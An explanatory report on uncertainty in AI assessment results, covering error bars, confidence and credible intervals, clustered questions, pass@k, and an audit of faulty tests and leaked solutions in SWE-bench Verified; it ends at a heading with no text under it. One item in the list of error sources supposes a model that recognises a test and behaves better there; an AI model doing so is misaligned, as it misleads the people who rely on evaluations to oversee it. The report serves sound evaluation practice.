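# Uncertainty in the results of AI assessments

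## What an assessment result is and how it can be wrong

An AI assessment is any test, trial, audit or formal check of an AI system that ends in a score, a certificate, or a pass or fail. Developers use assessments to compare models and decide whether one is ready for release. Regulators use them to decide which systems to allow, and customers use them to decide which to buy. Assessors may give a language model a few hundred exam questions, count the crashes of driverless cars over millions of miles, or prove mathematically that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. Any of these results can be wrong, and there are statistical methods for estimating by how much.

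This report is about uncertainty in an assessment's result. A separate literature covers the confidence a model assigns to its own answers, such as an image classifier giving the label "stone wall" a probability of 88%. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a proposal for an international standard, concerns uncertainty of this second kind, within AI systems and their predictions. A model whose stated confidence is accurate can still receive a misleading test score.

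### The recorded number and the target quantity

Suppose a company wants to know how often an AI assistant answers customers' questions correctly. An assessor writes 200 questions, runs the assistant on each, and marks 180 of the answers correct, so the recorded number is 90%. The target quantity, which the assessment is meant to find, is the share of correct answers over all the questions customers will ask, most of which nobody has seen yet.

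Measurement scientists call the quantity they want to measure the measurand. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the work of a joint committee of eight international organisations, defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after the measurement. On this view, a score of 90% is incomplete without a statement of how far off it may be. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, also treats a score as a noisy estimate of a quantity defined over a wider population. Reporting uncertainty has spread slowly in AI. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic found that error bars were largely missing from question-and-answer tests. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a more recent survey of the methods, still describes their adoption as uneven.

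The gap between the recorded number and the target quantity has two parts, random error and systematic error. Random error varies between repetitions and shrinks with more data. Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction, so more data do not reduce it. Seryakov, in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, describes buying two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths. Measuring a cube fifty times with one of them averages out the error from an unsteady hand but not the error in the ruler itself.

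*UniCode* (2025), a paper on testing models' ability to write code, illustrates the same point with numbers. Suppose that 6% of the items in a test are faulty, and that a model solves 80% of the sound items and gets credit on half of the faulty ones. Its expected score is 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 50% = 78.2%, which is 1.8 points below the true value of 80%. With 500 items, the random error is about ±3.6 points, which hides the shift. With 50,000 items, the random error would fall to about ±0.4 points but the shift would still be 1.8, so the error bars would typically exclude the true value.

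### Random error in a score of 180 out of 200

The size of the random error follows from a short calculation. Score each item 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the system gets a randomly drawn item right. The item's score then has mean p. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

Variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has variance np(1−p). Dividing the total by n to get the average score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is the square root of that:

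SE = √(p(1−p)/n).

Because p is unknown, the assessor uses the observed 0.90 in its place and gets a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. In large samples the average score closely follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The approximate 95% confidence interval is therefore 90% ± 4.2 points, or 85.8% to 94.2%. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

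The formula rests on assumptions that real tests often break. Miller treats the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, but few test writers choose questions that way. The formula also assumes that questions are independent, and questions about the same passage of text are not. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. Finally, the bell curve fits poorly when samples are small or scores are near 0% or 100%. If a system got all 200 questions right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the result has no uncertainty. Other intervals work better in these cases.

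### What the interval means

The "95%" describes the procedure. If many assessors each drew 200 fresh items and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the target quantity, provided every assumption held. This does not mean that the interval from 85.8% to 94.2% has a 95% probability of containing it. Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory in the 1930s, considered whether one could say this of an interval already computed and wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, 2015).

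Morey and colleagues show why with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two independent measurements of the same quantity. If the first is larger than the second, it reports the range from minus infinity to infinity; otherwise it reports an empty range. Half of all repetitions give a range that contains the true value, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet anyone who sees the range knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

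The interval also does not predict where a repeat of the test will land. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, calculate that under ideal conditions a second study of the same size has only an 83% chance of producing an estimate inside the first study's 95% interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies of how people read statistics, reports that a high proportion of respondents misread intervals by overstating the certainty that they contain the true value.

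A 95% credible interval can be read the way most people want to read a confidence interval, as a range that has a 95% probability of containing p. Calculating it starts with a prior, the set of probabilities that the assessor gives to the possible values of p before seeing the data. The assessor multiplies each of these by the probability of getting 180 out of 200 if that value were true, then rescales the products to add up to 1. These are the updated probabilities, and the interval covers 95% of their total. If the prior treats every value of p as equally likely, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%, close to the confidence interval. A prior equivalent to having already seen 100 other items, 80 of them answered correctly, would move it to about 83% to 90%. Reports of a credible interval should therefore include the prior.

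The choice between the two intervals seldom makes much difference for a plain score on a few hundred items. It matters more when data are scarce or failures are rare. Both intervals depend on a statistical model of how the data arose, which is why Greenland and colleagues call confidence intervals only a "best-case measure" of uncertainty.

### Where the errors enter

Errors get into an assessment at eight points, listed here roughly in the order in which they arise.

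1. Choice of items. A different 200 questions would have given a different score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, traced about 80% of the variance of the estimated score to differences between items.
2. Variation between runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. Setting that randomness (the "temperature") to zero does not fully cure it: Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone gave standard deviations of up to nine points.
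3. Prompt and tools. The wording and layout of the instructions, and the software that the system may use, also move the score. Effects vary enormously, from a 76-point spread due to formatting in one study that Messing cites to a range of 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts in Messing's own MMLU test.
4. Answer key and grader. A wrong key turns right answers into failures, and a grader makes mistakes of its own. In *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026), a small older model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as judge and agreed with human assessments of correctness on 71.7% of 1,182 prompts.
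5. Leakage of test items into training. A model that met the questions during training may be recalling answers instead of working them out. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) notes that the assumption that models have not overfitted the test set is becoming hard to maintain.
6. Mismatch with real use. Test items may be easier, cleaner or differently mixed than the cases that come up in practice. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, point out that the usual estimate of a failure rate counts every test input equally, although some situations on the road are far more common than others.
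7. A system that behaves differently when tested. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave better in the test, and then even a large and realistic set of items gives the wrong picture.
8. Changes to the system after the test. Developers update models, users find new uses for them, and the surroundings change, so that a result that was right in March may be out of date by June.

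Of everything on the list, the interval of ±4.2 points covers only the choice of items and, if each question ran once, the variation between runs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, is unusually explicit about what its 95% intervals cover and leave out. They allow for the choice of its 225 short scenarios but not for variation from rewording the prompts.

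Adding items does not close the gap. In simplified form, Messing writes the variance of a score as

σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(graders)/M,

where N, V and M are the numbers of items, prompt wordings and graders, and each σ² is the variance that comes from that source. An assessor with one prompt and one grader can raise N for ever and only the first term will fall. In Messing's simulations the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value less and less often as N grew, because it narrowed around a number that the prompt and the grader had already displaced. On two real tasks, one on safety and one on political ideology, the ordinary standard error was 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected one. Whether an error is random or systematic thus depends partly on what the assessor repeats. The effect of a prompt is systematic in a test with one prompt, and becomes random error, which averaging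 can reduce, once the assessor draws many prompts.

Such errors are hard to find without suspecting them first. Seryakov asked a small language model to play a poker hand against opponents with different names, 400 times per name, which kept the random error fairly low. With one male and one female name, the model looked sexist. With ten names, the pattern changed to a bias about particular names, and the model played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma. At another temperature, the bias applied to different names. An error bar on the first experiment would not have shown that the result depended on the choice of names and the temperature.

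Repetition helps even less with leakage, mismatch with real use, altered behaviour under test and later changes. If an exam has leaked, a thousand reruns will agree closely even though the leak affects every one of them. These problems affect validity, which is how well the recorded number represents the target quantity, and assessing them requires evidence from outside the test. The JCGM guide warns against leaving any meaningful source out of an uncertainty statement, because the omission can lead to a wrong decision about whether a product meets its specification.

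### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. That person could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would resolve the uncertainty about the next toss. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from chance variation is called aleatoric.

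Assessments contain uncertainty from both chance and lack of knowledge. Chance determines whether a model that samples its words gets a borderline question right on the next run. An assessor may not know whether the answer key has mistakes or the questions leaked, but someone could find out. The standard error involves both kinds of uncertainty. Chance decided which 200 questions went into the test, so the assessor does not know p, though more questions would reduce this lack of knowledge.

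The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that probability, understood as degree of belief, is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged supporters of other methods to produce a task that probability could not do better. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a practical argument for the same view, that a person who must decide now acts on the total uncertainty, whatever its source. Measurement science largely works this way. The JCGM guide separates uncertainties that come from statistics on repeated data (Type A) from those that come from other information (Type B), then expresses both as standard uncertainties and combines them. An assessor who has not checked the answer key in the *UniCode* example could judge that between 2% and 10% of the items are faulty, and would then carry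 forward a downward shift of between 0.6 and 3 points.

The opposing argument starts with the coin and the Swahili word. Giving both a single probability of 50% hides the difference between them. That difference matters whenever a decision can wait, as an assessor's often can, because lack of knowledge is a reason to collect evidence. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) states more generally that representing lack of knowledge requires something richer than a single probability distribution. A follower of Lindley can reply by assigning probabilities to the possible probabilities, with a narrow spread for a coin known to be fair and a wide one for an untested coin. This works well when there are some data, but when there are almost none, somebody has to choose the spread, and that choice largely determines the answer.

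How much this matters depends on the kind of doubt. Burton and Herd use a scale that starts with randomness, measured by a variance, and moves through degrees of belief to doubt about how complete the evidence is. At the top, nobody can assume they know how the system produces its outcomes, and only a rough ranking is possible. Sampling error belongs near the bottom, while doubt about whether a model behaves differently outside the test can belong near the top.

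For the upper part of that scale, some authors turn to soft computing, which Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, named. *Roles of Soft Computing and Fuzzy Logic* (Zadeh, 1998) gives its guiding principle as exploiting a tolerance for imprecision, uncertainty and partial truth to get workable, low-cost solutions. Zadeh defined the field broadly, including neural networks, evolutionary search and probabilistic computing. *Some reflections on soft computing, granular computing and their roles* (Zadeh, 1998) describes its members as mostly complementary, whereas Lindley saw rivals. Ruspini observes that people use the term in various senses. For assessment results, the relevant sense is narrower than Zadeh's and covers methods that reason with partial belief, partial truth or imprecise numbers. For example, belief functions let an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted, and fuzzy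 sets let a statement such as "the lighting was poor" be true to a degree.

These methods still need good inputs. *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Shafer, 1987) presented belief functions as a looser use of probability and insisted that even they require a carefully designed argument. Burton and Herd similarly complain that attempts to compute confidence in a safety argument, with either belief functions or Bayesian methods, start from values that are themselves uncertain and rest on judgement.

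### False pass and false fail

Many assessments end in a pass or fail verdict, and an error in the underlying number can make that verdict wrong. A false pass accepts a system that does not meet the requirement, and a false fail rejects one that does. In manufacturing, the chances of these two mistakes are called consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the party each mistake harms.

Random error alone makes false passes and false fails common when a system's true rate is close to the required rate. Suppose the requirement is 88% and a system passes if it gets at least 176 of 200 items right. A system whose true rate is 87% will pass more than a third of the time, and one whose true rate is 89% will fail more than a quarter of the time. With a fixed number of items, raising the pass mark makes false passes rarer but false fails more common, and lowering it does the reverse. Somebody therefore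 has to choose the balance in advance, by setting a decision rule that turns the result and its uncertainty into pass, fail or inconclusive.

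## Error bars for a benchmark score on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for testing and comparing AI models. Specialists in biology, chemistry and physics wrote its 198 hard multiple-choice questions about their fields. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 22 language models to these questions and to two other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the work in February 2026 as report AI 800-3.

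### These questions, or all questions like them

A reported score of 90% may be an estimate of either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy, as Keller and colleagues call it, is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those, including ones nobody has written.

The two need different error bars. Let x be the probability that the model gets a particular question right. Var(x) is its variance between questions, and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same question. With n questions and K runs of each, the squared standard errors are

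benchmark accuracy: σ²/(nK)

generalized accuracy: Var(x)/n + σ²/(nK).

The error bar on a GPQA Diamond score depends on whether the 198 questions are treated as fixed or as a sample from a larger population. If they are fixed, the score varies only between runs, and its variance is σ²/(nK), where n is the number of questions, K is the number of runs per question, and σ² is the average variance between runs on the same question. If they are a sample, the choice of questions adds a second term, Var(x)/n, where x is the expected score on a question. More runs reduce the first term but not the second.

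Miller considers a simple case in which x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6. With 198 questions and ten runs of each, the 95% interval is then ±1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.4 points for generalized accuracy.

Suppose that two models score 4 points apart and that their values of x have a correlation of 0.5. The interval for the difference is ±2.5 points on these exact questions, so the higher-scoring model is clearly better at them. For the wider population of questions, the interval is ±4.8 points, so the two could be equally good, and the higher-scoring model may only be better suited to the 198 questions the specialists happened to write.

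Someone choosing a model usually cares about how it will perform on new questions, so generalized accuracy is the natural target. But the GPQA Diamond questions are not a random sample from a larger pool, so how well the interval applies to a laboratory's real questions is a matter of validity.

### Three estimators

NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares three ways of computing the interval. On GPQA Diamond, the three methods gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths.

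| Estimator | Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Divide the standard deviation of the results by √n | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Run each question several times and work from the averages | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Generalized linear mixed model | Fit a model of abilities and question difficulties | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

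The simple-average method gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the standard deviation of the results includes differences between questions, which do not matter when the questions are fixed. In Miller's evenly spread case, the method gives ±7.0 points for one run of 198 questions, but the correct figure for benchmark accuracy is ±5.7.

A mixed model describes every answer at once. Let p_ij be the probability that model i gets question j right. The simplest version for data of this kind is

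log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = α + β_i + r_j, where r_j ~ N(0, σ_r²).

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. On the right, α is a baseline, β_i is the ability of model i relative to it, and r_j is the easiness of question j. Abilities are "fixed effects", meaning that each model gets its own number. Easiness is a "random effect", meaning that the analyst treats the questions as draws from a bell curve and estimates its variance, σ_r², from the data. Treating the questions as draws lets the result apply to new questions.

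Analysts choose random effects to suit the test. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares six versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items, with a random effect for each item and each of nine subtests. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), language models answered yes/no questions about 200 research papers, and the analysis includes a random effect for each paper.

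The analyst gets generalized accuracy from the fitted model by averaging the probability of a right answer over the bell curve of question easiness, because using only the typical question's easiness gives the wrong result. If α + β_i = 2 and σ_r = 2, the AI model gets a question of typical difficulty right 88% of the time, but its average over all questions is about 78%, because harder questions lower its accuracy more than easier ones raise it.

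The narrower intervals require stronger assumptions. The equation above gives each question the same easiness for every model, so it does not fit a model that is weak only in chemistry. It also assumes a bell curve, which fits badly if a system gets most questions either always right or always wrong. NIST acknowledges the extra assumptions and notes that fitting the statistical model provides some ways to check them. An assessor could reasonably report the regression-free interval as the main result and the mixed model's interval as a refinement.

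The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may be poor. A question that is unexpectedly hard for every model is worth checking for a wrong answer key.

### Variance between questions and between runs

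For a model with average accuracy p, the variance between questions and the variance between runs add up to p(1 − p). A single run doesn't show how that total is split. A score of 83% could come from a model that gets the same 83% of questions right every time, in which case all the variance is between questions, or from a model that has an 83% chance of getting each question right, in which case all the variance is between runs.

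NIST found a milder version of this contrast in BIG-Bench Hard. Models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). Their answers to a given question were more consistent from run to run on "Penguins in a Table" than on "Formal Fallacies", but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

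*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, reports a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs and a total uncertainty of 0.17 for a score from one run. Variation between runs therefore contributed about 22% of the variance (0.08²/0.17²), and the choice of questions contributed the other 78%. Averaging the score over many runs would only reduce the uncertainty from 0.17 to 0.15.

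The split also matters to users. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, points out that targeted fixes are possible when a model fails on a fixed set of tasks but not when its failures are unpredictable. It recommends running each task several times, and the researchers themselves use five runs.

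The number of runs worth doing depends on how much of the variance is between runs rather than between questions. In Miller's evenly spread case, two runs cut the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run variation. The model would then always answer correctly a question it had got right 60% of the time, and always miss one it had got right 40% of the time. In the evenly spread case, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning cannot reduce it.

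### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far do not allow for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or one problem translated into several languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ),

where s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

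Suppose a test has five questions on each of 40 passages, and a model gets all five right on 36 passages and all five wrong on the other four. Its score is 180 out of 200, with an ordinary standard error of 2.1 points and a clustered one of 4.7. The clustered figure is the standard error for 40 independent questions, because the five answers on each passage give no more information than one. Real cases fall between this extreme and full independence. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

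For planning, survey statisticians use a shortcut formula in which grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of school maths problems from templates. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

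With ρ = 0.74, the shortcut predicted that concentrating the problems would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The shortcut assumes an unlimited supply of templates. In this test, the 100-template samples included a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. A formula that accounts for this gives 3.49.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu also tried resampling whole groups from the finished test, a method related to Miller's correction. With ten templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with tasks from two code repositories and 0% with tasks from one. A test with one group contains no evidence about how much groups differ. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and widened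 the ordinary interval to match, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on these concentrated tests.

### Comparing two models and planning a test

When two models answer the same questions, an assessor can compare them question by question. Subtracting the scores cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' scores, the standard error of the difference is

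SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B ).

Suppose that on GPQA Diamond both models get 150 questions right, only model A gets another 20, only model B gets another 8, and both miss the remaining 20. Model A scores 85.9% and model B 79.8%, a difference of 6.1 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives an interval of ±7.4 points, so the difference could be noise. But the correlation between the two models' results, r, is 0.52, and pairing the results by question narrows the interval to ±5.2 points, which excludes zero. Pairing requires only that assessors keep the results for each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when variation between runs is the larger source of noise and assessors have reduced it by averaging over runs.

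The same quantities determine how many questions a test needs. Miller gives

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance across questions in the difference between the models, and the σ²/K terms account for variation between runs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between runs, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller mistakenly derives 1/9 from evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5. That correlation gives ω² = 1/12 and 727 questions, while 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

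Miller also applies the formula to a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. With ω² = 1/9 and a variance of 1/6 between runs, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one run and 7.5 with ten. Even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6 points. Strong models tend to agree on more questions, which lowers ω² and makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. But GPQA Diamond scores provide little support for ranking models that are 1 or 2 points apart.

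### Small tests and scores near 100%

All of these intervals rely on the bell-curve approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with a known true accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained it. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

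One replacement is the Wilson interval. The usual method computes the standard error from the observed score p̂. Wilson's method instead keeps every possible true accuracy p for which the observed score would be unsurprising, meaning that p̂ lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from p. Solving for p gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

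This moves the centre slightly towards 50% and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. For GPQA Diamond the results are as follows.

| Right answers out of 198 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 85.7% to 94.1% | 84.9% to 93.4% |
| 195 | 96.8% to 100.2% | 95.6% to 99.5% |
| 198 | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% |

A Bayesian alternative is the credible interval with a flat prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. After s right answers out of n, the 95% credible interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. In all three cases in the table, its endpoints are within about a tenth of a percentage point of the Wilson interval's.

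Bowyer and colleagues found that both alternatives performed well at every test size when the questions were independent. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval, since they drew the true accuracies from the same flat prior that it uses. They also tried other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%. The Bayesian intervals for that distribution were too wide in small tests, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

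How much this objection matters for GPQA Diamond depends on the score. For a model whose true accuracy is 90%, exact calculation shows that the usual 95% interval from 198 questions contains the true value about 95% of the time. For a model at 98%, this falls to about 90%, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval. The objection therefore matters most for the best models and for sub-scores such as chemistry alone. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works for thousands of questions but decline to name a cut-off. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason not to use it by default. However, it does not correct for grouped questions, which nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM.

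### Agents that operate a computer

Tests of computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing on a screen, combine grouped tasks with small numbers of runs. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of treating each task as an independent coin toss. Tasks in the same app share menus and layouts, and each task can start from different data or a different screen.

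Assessors often run each task only three times. An agent then tends to succeed every time or never, which gives the usual confidence interval zero width. In simulations based on real results, the usual interval contained an agent's true success rate on a task 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

D'Oro and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in a whole test's score with a bootstrap, which resamples the results many times and measures how much the average varies. When they resampled only the runs, their 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the starting conditions as well raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks raised it to 95%. They kept their 15 apps fixed, so in Keller's terms the interval generalises to new tasks in those apps but not to other apps.

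They also object to a popular score called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. The score makes sense for writing code, where a programmer can generate five programs, test them all and keep one that works. It makes less sense for an agent that sends payments, because a later success does not undo a payment to the wrong person.

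To show what pass@k can measure, D'Oro and colleagues wrote a script of about one megabyte that replays recorded clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. For each task, it stores a sequence that once worked for a leading model. On the benchmark OSWorld, the script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks and the model on 70.6%. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, the figures were 41.5% for the script and 32.7% for the model.

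If a task always starts in the same state and the software always responds in the same way, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. The script therefore succeeds whenever at least one of the k recorded attempts did, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as pass@k. The gap on MobileWorld is within the error of an unpaired comparison of 96 tasks, but the criticism holds even if the script did not beat the model, because a program that cannot see the screen should not come close. On DigiWorld, the paper's own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

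### Getting it right every time

Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is more relevant than pass@k to a user who needs every attempt to succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) use it in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

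Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the estimates come from counting the possible sets of four answers:

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4), and pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model with five right answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% on that question, a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying pass^4 over the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right.

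| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 4 tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on a single try and average 86% when all 16 answers must be right. Small differences between models grow under the stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind under the stricter rule.

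GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right 70% of the time. Repeating a question lowers its score by 0.3 points, and most of the drop comes from requiring correct answers to four different questions. Averaged over all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from answers that changed between runs.

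With 136 families, the 95% intervals for the last column range from ±4.3 to ±6.4 points across the five models, which is too wide to rank models with adjacent scores without a paired comparison. All five models got at least one answer right in every family, a score of 100% with a reported Wilson interval of 97.3% to 100%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. This makes the test harder than a random sample of simple tasks, so the 86% does not estimate how often these models fail at everyday requests. It also does not show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked the human testers to answer the variants or to repeat a question. On a single try, the testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than any of the five models achieved.

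## Faulty graders and answer keys, as in SWE-bench Verified

The standard error of a score does not account for mistakes in grading. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, is a well-documented case of faulty grading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the grading works and why the company, which created the benchmark in 2024, stopped using it.

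Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where someone had reported a bug or asked for a feature and a programmer had changed the code to resolve the issue. The AI model gets the report and the code from before that change, and writes its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model is never shown. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after a proper fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

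Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other changes that solve the same problem. OpenAI had tried to remove unfair problems at the start by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed.

### What the audit found

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI chose 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

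In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. For example, one original change had resolved three separate issues with a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. The last seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

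The audit also found leaked solutions. The problems and their fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced the parameter.

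To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a problem's identifier. GPT-5 could see the solutions while asking, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. The published evidence gives examples but no count of leaked problems, so it does not show how many points the leaks added to any model's score.

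OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

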